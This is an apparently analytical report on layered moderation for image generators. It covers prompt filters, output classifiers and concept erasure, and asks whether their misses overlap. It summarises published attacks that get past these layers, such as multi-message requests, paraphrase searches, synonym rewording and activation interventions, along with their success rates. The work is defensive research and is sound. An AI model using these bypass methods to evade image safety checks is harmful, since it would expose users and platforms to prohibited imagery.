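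Some moderation models let the operator write the rules. The Decoder describes Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral that applies such rules to text and images together. Operators need this flexibility because content suitable for a cybersecurity tool might be harmful on a mental health platform. To train the model, Mistral took pairs of policies that are easy to confuse and had a language model rewrite safe text so that it violated one policy but not the other. This should make the model better at applying unfamiliar rules exactly as written, including any drafting mistakes, in every layer where the operator uses it.

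Using one model to check both text and images adds another common cause of failure. If an extremist group adopts a new symbol after the model is trained, the model may recognise neither the symbol's name in a prompt nor the symbol in a picture. A faulty update could also weaken both checks at once. However, such a model can judge an uploaded photograph together with the instruction for editing it, which is a good reason to accept the risk. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of its deliberately difficult prompts ended with an unsafe picture reaching the user, but this figure covers the whole stack and does not show which checks missed the same request.

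In an earlier case, DALL·E 3 used one output classifier for two jobs. When the classifier detected a racy picture, the pipeline sent the prompt back to the generator and used the same classifier to steer the second attempt away from whatever had triggered it. A picture that the classifier misses therefore gets no corrective steering. The steering may also lead to pictures that score well on the classifier without being harmless. OpenAI found the method useful for borderline cases. The launched version produced unintended or borderline racy pictures 0.7% of the time on a set of prompts designed to elicit them.

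### How text encoders represent harmful prompts

Using a different encoder for one of the layers might remove CLIP as a possible common cause of failure, but whether that would help depends on how different the encoders are.

CLIP's text encoder places a marker at each end of the prompt, pads the rest and produces 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Qi and colleagues examined the vector at the closing marker, the end-of-text token, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In every prompt from two test sets, one of photo captions and one of adversarial prompts, this token drew more on the other tokens than any other position did. This isn't very surprising, since CLIP is trained to match images with the vector at this position. They also describe a shift from scattered attention in the early layers to attention on meaningful words in the later ones, but the share of attention on key words rose only from 0.813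 to 0.821 for the captions and from 0.747 to 0.752 for the adversarial prompts.

The end-of-text vectors of harmless and adversarial prompts form separate clusters. Qi and colleagues measured the separation by maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two sets of vectors have the same distribution and increases as they differ more. The discrepancy was 0.993 between harmless captions and machine-generated strings with little readable meaning, and 0.496 between the captions and harmful prompts in fluent but indirect language. Style probably accounts for part of the separation, because the captions and the harmful prompts came from different datasets and a garbled string would stand out in almost any encoder. But the harmless set did include some prompts with wording that could seem harmful, such as dresses in "nude tones" and a medical exercise about gunshot wounds.

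SafeGuider's prompt filter is a small network that classifies this one vector, and the full system kept attack success rates at or below 5.48% in the paper's tests. Like InGuard, the filter depends on the generator's own encoder. If the encoder loses the prohibited meaning of a prompt, the filter cannot detect that meaning, but the generator cannot draw it either, so the miss does no harm. However, the meaning may be missing from this vector and survive in the other 76, which the generator receives and the filter does not. The filter may also misclassify a vector that contains all the information it needs.

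Other encoders behave similarly. Qi and colleagues found that the end-of-text token plays the same role in OpenCLIP and T5. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP used by Stable Diffusion 2.1, and T5 is a language model that encodes prompts for Flux.1 alongside CLIP. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with T5 and with the larger OpenCLIP encoder from SDXL. In each encoder, removing the unsafe directions disturbed unsafe terms the most, terms that were allowed but near the boundary less, and ordinary terms the least, though the amounts differed.

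These results suggest that changing the encoder will not by itself give a layer new weaknesses, but they don't show that the weaknesses are identical. Both studies describe how harmful and harmless text is generally arranged within each encoder, but neither compares the individual prompts that CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5 put on the wrong side of the boundary. Phi depends on those prompts.

### Moving a safety direction between models

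A more direct test is to measure something in one model and use it in another. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, did this with language models and image generators. They began with 1,000 pairs of prompts, each describing the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version, and computed the average difference between the two in a language model such as Llama 3.1:

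safety direction = average of [h(safe prompt) − h(unsafe prompt)]

where h is the model's final internal vector for the prompt, averaged over its tokens. They then encoded 27,000 harmless texts with both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and fitted a map from one space to the other. The map carried the safety direction across. During generation they added it, multiplied by a strength α, to each token's vector in the target encoder. No unsafe example entered the target model at any stage of this preparation.

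The test used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a public benchmark of prompts associated with inappropriate pictures. An image counted as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it.

| Direction added to the text encoder | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Measured in the target with unsafe examples | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
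| From Llama, by a linear map | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| From Llama, by an orthogonal map | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| From a text naming the unsafe categories | 14.9% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 28.3% |

The evidence is clearest for the two Flux models, where a random direction hardly changed the results and the direction from Llama removed most of the unsafe pictures. With the linear map, the imported direction came within three percentage points of the target's own direction on all four generators, at nearly the same image quality. The 0.2% for Z-Image-Turbo is weaker evidence, because even a random direction removed almost half of the unsafe pictures there, and the orthogonal map badly damaged the images. Their FID, a measure of distance from a set of reference images, rose from 31.7 to 73.5.

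A text definition that works in one encoder can work poorly in another. In the last row of the table, steering away from a string of category names roughly halved the unsafe images from Flux1-Schnell but did nothing useful for Qwen-Image.

Poppi and colleagues conclude that the models share safety-relevant structure, and they are probably right about the average direction. Llama and T5 come from different companies and have different designs. If such different models arrange harmful and harmless text in compatible ways, a prompt that one misplaces may well be misplaced in the other. But the experiment transferred what the models get right. Testing whether they miss the same prompts would require comparing the prompts that still produced unsafe pictures under each source model's direction, which can't be done from the published averages.

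The question is becoming more relevant because general language models are replacing CLIP as text encoders. Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo encode prompts with models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and FLUX.2 [dev] uses Mistral Small 3.2, which can also expand the user's prompt before encoding it. Operators also use language models as prompt filters, so the filter and the encoder may again be closely related models.

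### When the filter and the generator disagree

A prompt filter with its own network usually tokenizes and encodes text differently from the generator, and it is trained to classify prompts rather than to produce images. A prompt may therefore look harmless in the filter's representation while the generator's representation keeps the prohibited content. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) exploited this discrepancy against six combinations of prompt filter and generator and obtained unsafe images from an average of 29.2% or 33.3% of prompts, depending on which of two image classifiers judged the results.

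Independence is more useful between some parts of a pipeline than others. A prompt filter benefits from resembling the generator, because a prompt is dangerous only if the generator makes something harmful from it. An output classifier benefits from differing from the prompt filter, because it has to catch what the filter missed. A pipeline could get some of both benefits by using one encoder for the generator and the prompt filter, and an unrelated network to check the image. In a chat product, the filter also needs to see the revised prompt. The monitor in OpenAI's pipeline presumably does, since it checks the input to the image tool.

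### Does a check on the picture make up for a weak check on the text?

Suppose a strangely worded prompt gets past the filter and produces an explicit picture that shows the same thing as one from a plainly worded prompt. A classifier that receives only the pixels should be equally likely to catch either picture. For requests of this kind, phi would be close to 0 even if both layers used CLIP. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when harmless words that led to prohibited pictures exposed a weakness in its input classifiers, and it cited those cases as a reason to have several layers.

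Sometimes the prompt contains no sign that the picture will be unsafe. Early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally made suggestive pictures, especially of women, from prompts about a picnic or a surprised face. A check on the picture could have stopped these outputs, which no prompt check could reasonably have caught.

The argument holds only if indirect wording produces a picture as explicit as plain wording would, and if the second check ignores the prompt. Indirect wording may instead produce a vaguer or more stylised picture, which is harder to classify. OpenAI trains its monitor to reason about the intent of a prompt as well as the policy. If such a monitor receives the prompt when it judges the picture, misleading text could affect the verdicts on both the prompt and the picture.

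Other content is ambiguous in both the prompt and the image. Nudity in a medical setting was one of the edge cases that early versions of DALL·E 3 got wrong. Both the request and the image may seem clinical, whatever the user wants the image for. A photorealistic image of two politicians shaking hands at a meeting that never took place is harmful because it is false, but that can't be determined from the prompt or the image, which both depict an ordinary event. A text filter and an image classifier may both miss such requests even if they share no components.

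Both arguments can hold for the same pipeline. Take a filter that misses 20% of harmful requests and a classifier that misses 10%, as before. Suppose that 90% of the requests lead to unmistakably harmful pictures, and that the filter misses 15% of these and the classifier 5%. The other 10% are ambiguous, and the filter misses 65% of them and the classifier 55%. If the misses are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is 4.25%, about twice the 2% found by multiplying the overall miss rates, and the ambiguous requests account for 84% of the joint misses.

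In this example, the classifier catches 95% of the unmistakable pictures that got past the filter but only 45% of the ambiguous ones. Replacing CLIP in one of the layers would do little to raise the 45%. A clearer policy or information from outside the request, such as whether the meeting happened, might help. The 95% applies only if people change nothing but the wording. It could be lower against an adaptive attacker, who can also look for pictures that are explicit to a human viewer but that the classifier misses.

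## Benchmarks that test each layer separately

The miss rates in that example are invented. Researchers measure real ones with benchmarks, running one layer at a time on a fixed set of prompts or pictures. Any estimate for a whole stack has to start from such measurements, which vary widely. A word list missed 84% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark and about 15% in another.

### Filters and classifiers against human labels

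In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues tested ten prompt filters and seven output classifiers against human labels. They tested the filters on 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 ordinary harmful prompts in nine categories, and 2,000 adversarial prompts from an existing collection. To test the classifiers, they generated images from 1,000 of the benchmark's prompts with ten text-to-image models and kept the 5,439 that people judged harmful. They measured false alarms on 6,000 harmless images.

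| Layer | What it checks | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 84.4% | 1.6% |
| Open-source text classifier | Prompt | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| Google moderation | Prompt | 24.1% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | Prompt | 56.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | Prompt | 16.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Prompt | 9.2% | 54.8% |
| Q16 | Picture | 59.1% | 6.4% |
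| Multi-headed classifier | Picture | 46.5% | 4.2% |
| Azure moderation | Picture | 78.6% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | Picture | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Picture | 13.6% | 2.9% |

A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. GPT-4o missed the fewest harmful prompts, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, which no operator could accept. Both rates also depend on the model's instructions. When Jin and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-4o-mini's instructions, its false alarm rate halved to 6.7% and its miss rate rose to 23.4%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current language models would probably do better on both rates.

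The prompt figures combine ordinary and adversarial prompts. Weighted by the number of prompts in each category, the published results show that OpenAI's service caught 70% of the adversarial prompts but only about 30% of the ordinary harmful ones. A difference in policy probably explains part of this gap. The service caught 5% of the copyright prompts and 16% of the disinformation prompts, and a general moderation service may not count either as a violation. Nobody designed the adversarial prompts to evade this service, so the 70% doesn't measure how well it would do against an adaptive attacker.

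Most of the prompt filters performed poorly on copyright prompts. The open-source text classifier caught 45% of them and Google's service caught 30%, although both caught more than 90% of the hate prompts. GPT-4o, a more capable model, caught 88% of the copyright prompts from the text alone, so the older filters' weakness comes from how they work or what their developers trained them on.

The researchers also relabelled I2P, a public prompt set that many erasure studies use, including the experiment on moving safety directions between models. They judged 36% of its prompts to be harmless or irrelevant to image safety, and another 35% to concern only copyright. Mislabelled prompts can inflate measurements of how often layers fail together. If a harmless prompt is labelled harmful, every layer that works correctly lets it through, and the evaluator records a miss by all of them.

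In a separate test, Jin and colleagues ran five automated attacks against a pipeline with GPT-4o-mini before the generator and the multi-headed classifier after it. Two of the attacks got past both layers on roughly half of all attempts, but no attack produced a harmful image more than 8.25% of the time on any of the seven generators reported. Most of what got through was harmless, so counting bypasses alone would have greatly overstated how often the pipeline let harmful images through.

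### Results by kind of content

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports results for 14 kinds of content separately, which makes it more useful for finding shared weaknesses. The researchers collected 12,251 prompts from earlier datasets, the web and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one to state the risky content clearly, removed near-duplicates, and dropped prompts that failed to produce the intended content in two strong generators. For each of the remaining 6,432 prompts, people wrote down which visible element made the resulting pictures risky.

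The judge, a small model with 3 billion parameters, receives the new picture and a description of the risky element, and decides whether the element is there. It was right 91.8% of the time, much more often than general-purpose detectors. Each prompt produces two pictures and counts as successful if the judge flags either one.

With no filters, the eight generators produced prohibited pictures from 77% to 92% of the prompts. The more capable ones generally had higher rates, presumably because they follow instructions better, but this pattern did not hold for pornography. PixArt-alpha produced pornography from only 21% of the explicit prompts, compared with 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but PixArt-alpha's rate for weapons was 93%. Its developers seem to have protected it only against pornography.

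The researchers then put four filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, first separately and then together. Two check the prompt (a word list and a text classifier) and two check the picture (a CLIP-based detector of sexual images and Q16). The table gives the share of prompts that still produced a prohibited picture. The last column, calculated from the published rates, assumes that the four filters fail independently within each kind of content.

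| Kind of content | No filter | Word list | Text classifier | Sexual-image detector | Q16 | All four | All four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Theft and robbery | 72.7% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 68.2% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
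| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% | 4.9% |
| Average of all 14 kinds | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 51.0% | 8.9% | 2.3% |

The word list did better here than any other single filter, which is surprising given the *JailbreakDiffBench* results. But the researchers wrote this list specifically for the benchmark's categories, because the existing public list missed too much, and GPT-4o's rewriting had made the prompts unusually plain. An operator with a ready-made list and real users would probably get a result closer to the *JailbreakDiffBench* figure.

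Although both picture classifiers are built on CLIP, one catches most pornography and hardly any blood, while the other does the reverse. A shared network evidently doesn't force two classifiers to miss the same pictures, at least when their developers trained them for different purposes. Neither classifier lowers the logo rate much, and the sexual-image detector leaves it unchanged at 73.7%. The averages of 66.2% and 51.0% don't show these differences between categories.

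Together, the four filters let through 8.9%, about four times as much as they would if they failed independently. Adding three filters to the word list removed only a quarter of what the list had let through. The clearest case is pictures of political figures. The text classifier alone stopped two thirds of them, but adding all three filters to the word list lowered the share let through only from 17.8% to 17.7%. For theft and robbery, by contrast, the three filters removed most of what the list had missed.

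Unlike the rest of the benchmark, this test runs several layers on the same prompts, and its results suggest that their misses overlap considerably. But the judge is wrong about 8% of the time. When it flags a harmless picture that every filter correctly passed, the result looks like a joint miss, and such errors could account for a sizeable part of the 8.9%. The published table also contains mistakes. It gives the text classifier's average as 17.0%, although the 14 rates in the row average 24.7%. For weapons, it shows the four filters together letting through more than the text classifier did alone, which is impossible if a block by any one of them stops the picture.

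One of the benchmark's five attack strategies often got past the word list but did worse than the other four against the text classifier. This suggests that two filters on the same text can fail on different adversarial prompts, even if they fail on some of the same ordinary ones.

### Erasure when the content is named, and when it isn't

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also tests nine defences inside the generator, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three methods that steer generation reduced the pornography rate only from 97.6% to between 86% and 88%. Three closed-form edits reduced it to between 40% and 67%, and three fine-tuning methods to between 3% and 46%. No method was best in every category. Of two fine-tuning methods, TRCE had the lower rate for pornography (3.2%, compared with 19.0% for MACE), but MACE had the lower rate for illegal activities (15.3%, compared with 40.1% for TRCE).

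MACE's low rates came with a drop in its CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 31.0 to 25.1. A model that often fails to draw what people ask for will also draw less prohibited content, so Zheng and colleagues insist that a collapsed generator does not count as successful erasure.

Chen and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking. They applied 13 methods to the same version of Stable Diffusion, using a list of 14 terms for nudity, violence and horror, and had a visual question-answering model judge the pictures. Their measure is

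erasure proportion = (N_original − N) / N_original

where N_original is the number of unsafe pictures from the unedited model and N is the number after erasure, so the undefended rate is already accounted for. Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting removed 91.8% of the unsafe pictures. MACE removed 33.5%, the closed-form method UCE 26.1%, and the two versions of ESD, an early and widely used fine-tuning method, only 5.4% and 7.9%. On the 4chan prompts, both versions of ESD produced slightly more unsafe pictures than the original model did.

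Differences in settings and judges must explain some of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues attribute ESD's poor result to settings that have to be tuned for each concept. The wording of the prompts is probably another cause. The prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* describe their content explicitly, while many of Chen and colleagues' prompts came from real users and only hint at it.

Wording has been known to matter since 2023, when Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. On average, the erased object appeared in 9.9% of pictures when the prompt named it, but in 57.9% when specially constructed inputs replaced the name. The researchers suggested that the methods were in effect filtering inputs and that the model still contained the knowledge of the object.

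*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that damage its ability to draw the concept at all. When the prompt named the erased concept, it was recognisable in only 0% to 4.4% of images across the seven methods tested. In another of the paper's tests, the rates ranged from 0.6% to 71.2%. The methods that held up best did more damage to the model's ability to draw other things. After one of them, a classifier recognised unrelated objects in only 52% of images, compared with 75% after Unified Concept Editing (UCE).

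Simple rewording is enough to expose the gap. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five concept-erasure methods on 206 concepts, comparing prompts that name a concept with prompts that use synonyms or ordinary descriptions. For example, a prompt can describe a dog's tail and temperament without using the word "dog". Most of the methods did noticeably worse on the synonyms and descriptions. Most also had more trouble preserving concepts that look like the erased one than preserving random ones.

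Erasure methods handle inputs other than text even less well. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that, with text prompts, three methods cut the rate at which named objects appeared from 96.1% to between 15.0% and 26.5%. When the input came from techniques used in image editing and personalisation, the rate exceeded 90% in the hardest setting. Chat products also offer image editing, although the hardest setting assumes access to the model's weights.

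By 2026 some methods resisted adversarial prompts much better, but they usually had drawbacks. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some robust training-based methods noticeably damage unrelated pictures and need a lot of computation, while editing methods that need less are often still unreliable under attack. In the newest audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues intervened on the internal activations of edited models without changing the prompts or the weights. Nudity reappeared in 48% to 77% of the pictures across five methods, compared with at most 6% for random interventions, but most artistic styles and copyrighted characters hardly came back. Shi and colleagues took the interventions from the original model, so the interventions may have supplied some of the missing knowledge. Customers of a hosted product also couldn't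 intervene this way, because they can't access the activations.

### Why a word list and erasure may overlap

A word list blocks prompts that name the prohibited thing, which concept erasure would also have handled. When a prompt only describes the thing, the list has nothing to match and erasure is at its weakest. The two layers would then overlap in what they block and what they miss. An operator who adds erasure behind a good word list may gain much less protection than the erasure rate for named concepts suggests, because the list stops most named requests before they reach the generator.

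One erasure method, SPM, has this dependence built in. To protect unrelated pictures, it measures how close the prompt's meaning is to the erased concept and reduces its effect when the two are far apart. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it removed only 5.5% of unsafe pictures.

The overlap is unlikely to be complete. A word list compares spellings, while erasure works on encoded text, where a synonym may have nearly the same vector as the listed word. Some erasure methods also depend less on wording. When Chen and colleagues tried adversarial prompts, AU, which retrains the text encoder against such prompts, removed 94.0% of unsafe pictures. MACE, which learns from unsafe images as well as text, removed 85.0%, and a plain negative prompt removed 34.3%. AU or MACE would probably complement a word list better than a method that only redirects a few phrases, if the operator can accept the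 loss of image quality. On everyday captions, MACE's FID was 51.2, against 17.8 for one version of ESD (lower is better).

All of this is an inference from separate tests. None of these benchmarks ran a word list and an edited model on the same prompts and reported how often both failed.

### Harmless things that are harmful together

Some content may be hard for every layer because no single part of it is prohibited. A syringe and white powder are each harmless, but a picture of the two together suggests drug use. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TwoHamsters, a benchmark built from 51 such pairs. It has 5,851 prompts that combine both concepts in a pair and 11,702 that contain only one. Three experts checked the pairs and the pictures. A purpose-built classifier then scored the experiments, counting a picture as harmful only if both concepts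 were visible and the combination looked unsafe.

The generators did little to prevent harmful combinations. FLUX.1 produced the harmful combination from 98.4% of the prompts, though this figure is probably too high because Zhang and colleagues had used FLUX.1 to select prompts that worked. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a lower rate of 41.5%, mostly because it drew both concepts less than half the time. When it did draw both, 85% of the pictures were harmful. OpenAI's GPT-image-2, which they tested through its developer interface, produced the combination from 84% of a smaller set of prompts.

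The filters varied far more. On pictures from FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion's own checker caught none of the harmful combinations and a detector of sexual images caught 0.6%. Q16 caught 52.9%, and LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model trained for moderation, caught 46.9%. The best single filter was a text classifier, which caught 83.1% from the prompts alone.

Zhang and colleagues also ran that text classifier and Q16 on the same inputs, which gives a joint miss rate. The text classifier missed 16.9% of cases and Q16 missed 47.1%. If they failed independently, both would miss 8.0% of cases. In the test, both missed 7.9%, so phi is almost exactly 0.

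That is very close to independence, but the text classifier seems to have achieved it partly by flagging too much. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it flagged about 35% of the safe cases. Independence alone doesn't make a filter useful, since one that blocked prompts at random would also be statistically independent of every other layer. At a threshold that flagged fewer safe cases, the classifier might miss more of the cases that are hard for Q16, but this can't be determined from the published averages.

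Erasure helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues tried nine erasure or steering methods on SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. The unmodified model produced harmful combinations from 77.3% of the prompts, and the best method reduced that to 55.4%. Among pictures that contained both concepts, the harmful share fell from 93.8% to 85.1% at best, so most of the improvement came from failing to draw one of the two. The methods also made the model worse at drawing unrelated concepts, which the original drew correctly 88.5% of the time and the edited versions between 67.0% and 78.2%. Such side effects are to be expected when engineers erase syringes to prevent pictures of drug use. Many of the methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which may have made them less effective on SDXL.

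So these combinations are hard for layers that look for one prohibited concept at a time, including most erasure methods and the older image classifiers. Training on such combinations raised the multi-headed classifier's detection rate from 21.5% to 90.6% when the test contained the same pairs, and to 68.3% when it contained new ones. Part of the shared weakness therefore comes from developers' choice of training data. More data of the same kind may not fix the lower detection rate on new pairs, since new associations keep appearing.

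### From separate rates to joint misses

These tests don't show how often both layers fail on the same request. GPT-4o-mini, the best prompt filter, missed 16.1% of harmful prompts, and GPT-4o, the best output classifier, missed 13.6% of harmful pictures. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.2%, but this assumes that the misses are independent. The benchmark doesn't report how often GPT-4o misses the pictures whose prompts got past GPT-4o-mini, and that rate could be much higher or lower than 13.6%. Both layers are weak on copyright, but that doesn't mean the same copyright prompt defeats both.

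Rates from different benchmarks are even harder to combine. Three benchmarks tested Q16, which missed 47% of harmful cases in one, 59% in another and about 65% in the third. The filter was nominally the same each time, but the pictures, the definition of harm and the judge all changed. Some automated judges were given the exact element to look for, others were asked a general question about the picture, and some judges were human. A strict judge labels more borderline pictures as harmful, and several layers are most likely to pass those pictures.

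The erasure figures are also limited by their age, since nearly all of them come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Zheng and colleagues note that many earlier editing methods depend too closely on its architecture to be transferred directly to Z-Image, a newer generator. An operator with a current model may have no equivalent of UCE to install, and so no measured miss rate for one.

The missing information is a table with one row per prompt and one column per layer, from which anyone could calculate phi. None of the papers behind the three benchmarks mentions releasing one. Jin and colleagues published their labelled prompts and evaluation code. Zhang and colleagues published their prompts and assigned each a fixed random seed so that others can regenerate the same pictures. *JailbreakDiffBench* comes closest, because its harmful pictures came from prompts in its own prompt test.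 Someone with the prompts, the pictures and a record of which prompt produced which picture could rerun every filter and classifier and save the individual verdicts. This would take far less work than building a new benchmark, since people have already done the labelling.

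## Experiments on pipelines with two or more layers

Several research groups have run prompt filters, edited generators and output classifiers together, and their results show that one input can defeat several layers at once. It is much harder to tell whether this happens more often than it would if the layers failed independently. Most of these groups were measuring how often an attack succeeded against the whole pipeline, and they tend to omit each layer's separate failure rate, which is needed to test for independence.

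*Transstratal Adversarial Attack* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), the broadest of these studies, reports an average success rate of 85.6% across 14 text-to-image models and 17 safety modules. It also reports that earlier attacks were largely ineffective against such layered defences, and that the new attack beat the best of them by 73.5%. If that means percentage points, the best earlier method averaged about 12%.

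Earlier attacks mostly targeted one layer at a time and failed against full stacks, so the layers don't all miss the same inputs. If they did, an input that got past one would have got past the rest. The 85.6% shows that some inputs do get past every layer and that a search can find them. Xie and colleagues attribute this to "overlapping vulnerabilities", but even independent layers miss some of the same requests by chance.

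### How a rare joint miss becomes a high success rate

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, measured how often prompts get past every filter without a directed search. They generated 10,000 random paraphrases of sexual prompts and counted those that passed the filters and still produced a picture close to the request. The share was 12.3% with a text filter, 2.7% with an image filter added, and 0.4% with a third filter that judges text and picture together.

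A joint miss rate of 0.4% sounds safe, but the probability of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A search that learns from refusals needs far fewer attempts. A success rate like the 85.6% can therefore occur even when the layers rarely fail together on any single input, and it gives almost no information about phi.

The figures from Wen and colleagues can't confirm that the two filters fail independently, though they describe the decline from 12.3% to 0.4% as multiplicative, which would suggest independence. The image filter passed 22% of the paraphrases that had passed the text filter. If the filters were independent, it would also pass 22% of the faithful paraphrases that the text filter blocked, but the published comparison has no run with the image filter alone to test this. The 12.3% also doesn't measure the text filter alone, since the researchers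 say they kept the generator's own image checker on throughout their experiments.

They also argue that layers can conflict, so that getting past one makes it harder to get past another. Suppose that each filter gives a prompt a score and rejects it at zero or above. Let ∇f₁ and ∇f₂ be the directions in which the two scores rise fastest. A small step of size ε that lowers the first score as quickly as possible changes the second by about

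−ε (∇f₁ · ∇f₂)

If the two directions are partly opposed, the product in brackets is negative and the second score rises. For example, a language model may flag odd wording that gets past a word list. This would help the operator, because it would give the layers a negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's sense. The evidence for it is indirect. One fixed way of rewording prompts succeeded 71% of the time against a word list and 56% against an image classifier, while another did better against image filters than against the filter that judges text and picture together. So the filters have different weaknesses, but this doesn't establish that defeating one makes a given request easier for another to detect.

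### VisionFlow with one filter and with two

The most useful comparison of single and combined filters comes from *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper simulates a chat product, VisionFlow, using Stable Diffusion 3.5, a conversation memory and interchangeable filters. The text filter checks each new message, the memory combines it with the earlier ones, and the image filter checks the resulting picture. One attack that spreads a request over several messages had an average success rate of 45.3% with only a text filter, 34.6% with only an image filter and 33.6% with both.

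On these averages, adding a text filter to an image filter gains one percentage point. This slightly understates the gain, because the image-only average includes two vision-language models that appear in none of the pairs. Weighting each image filter by the number of pairs it appears in gives an image-only average of 36.6% and a gain of three points.

The table lists the seven pairs. The last column is explained below.

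| Text filter | Image filter | Text filter alone | Image filter alone | Both | Break-even undefended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Image classifier | 48.7% | 36.0% | 36.3% | 48% |
| CLIP text detector | Image classifier | 40.0% | 36.0% | 43.7% | 33% |
| Word list | Q16 | 48.7% | 34.3% | 30.7% | 54% |
| CLIP text detector | Q16 | 40.0% | 34.3% | 29.3% | 47% |
| Word list | Stable Diffusion checker | 48.7% | 42.3% | 34.0% | 61% |
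| CLIP text detector | Stable Diffusion checker | 40.0% | 42.3% | 32.3% | 52% |
| OpenAI text moderation | OpenAI image moderation | 47.3% | 30.7% | 28.7% | 51% |

Take the OpenAI pair. Let U be the undefended rate in per cent, meaning the attack's success rate with both filters off. Of the requests that would succeed without filters, a share 47.3/U gets past the text filter and a share 30.7/U gets past the image filter. If the filters are independent, the share that gets past both is the product of the two. Multiplying by U turns this back into a share of all requests:

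combined rate = 47.3 × 30.7 / U

This equals the observed 28.7% when U is about 51%, the break-even value in the table. If the true undefended rate is higher, the two filters overlap more than independent filters would.

| Undefended rate | Combined rate if independent | Phi implied by the observed 28.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 28.7% | 0 |
| 60% | 24.2% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 18.2% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 14.5% | 0.62 |

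The same three measurements therefore fit two different accounts of the text filter. If U is 51%, the filter is weak. It stops about 6.5% of the requests that would otherwise succeed, and the same share of those that the image filter misses. If U is 80%, the text filter stops 41% of the requests when it works alone, but the image filter would have stopped nearly all of them. The operator needs a stronger text filter in the first case, and in the second case a text filter that stops more of the requests the image filter misses.

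### Estimating the missing undefended rate

Zhao and colleagues don't report the undefended success rate, U, which they could have measured with one more run with both filters off. With a single filter, the highest success rate they report is 48.7%, for the word list. Blocking requests can't raise the success rate, so U should be at least about that high.

The number of messages is more informative, because the attack sends extra messages after a refusal. A variant that never retried averaged 4.02 messages per request. The full attack also averaged 4.02 against the CLIP text detector, against the image classifier and against the two combined, so these filters probably refused nothing. If so, their success rates of 40.0%, 36.0% and 43.7% would be three separate measurements of the undefended rate, with an average of about 40%.

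This would also explain the strangest row in the table, where two filters together let through more than either did alone. That can't happen if the requests stay the same and the filters only block. If neither filter did anything, the three rates differ only by chance, which would mean that chance can move a result in this experiment by nearly eight points.

The two clues are somewhat inconsistent, since the attack's success rates against the word list and OpenAI's text filter were both well above 40%. This may be due to chance. The attack also rewords a request after a refusal, and the new wording may happen to produce a clearer picture. Without retries, the success rate against the OpenAI pair fell from 28.7% to 19.0%.

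The best estimate of the undefended rate is thus between 40% and 50%, and if that is right, VisionFlow provides no evidence that text and image filters share a weakness. The text filters added little because they were largely ineffective against this attack, as expected when each check covers only one message. The same filters might contribute much more on ordinary requests sent in a single message, but they might also overlap more with the image filters.

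Choosing a baseline is complicated because someone who faced no filters would have no reason to spread a request over several messages, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 might draw the plain version more reliably. Zhao and colleagues describe failures in which the attack got past every filter but the picture had lost most of its violence. On a baseline of plain requests, U could be well above 50%. Part of the difference would be a real benefit of the filters, since they force people into vaguer wording, but no one could attribute it to a particular layer or interpret it as overlap.

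The sample is also small. The row for the OpenAI pair matches the paper's main result on a set of 30 prompts, so the comparison evidently uses that set. Each rate must be an average over several runs, because 28.7% of 30 is 8.6, which is not a whole number. But repeated runs of the same 30 prompts are much less informative than new prompts. The difference between 30.7% and 28.7% is less than one prompt. The break-even value would be 58% if the true combined rate were 25%, and 44% if it were 33%.

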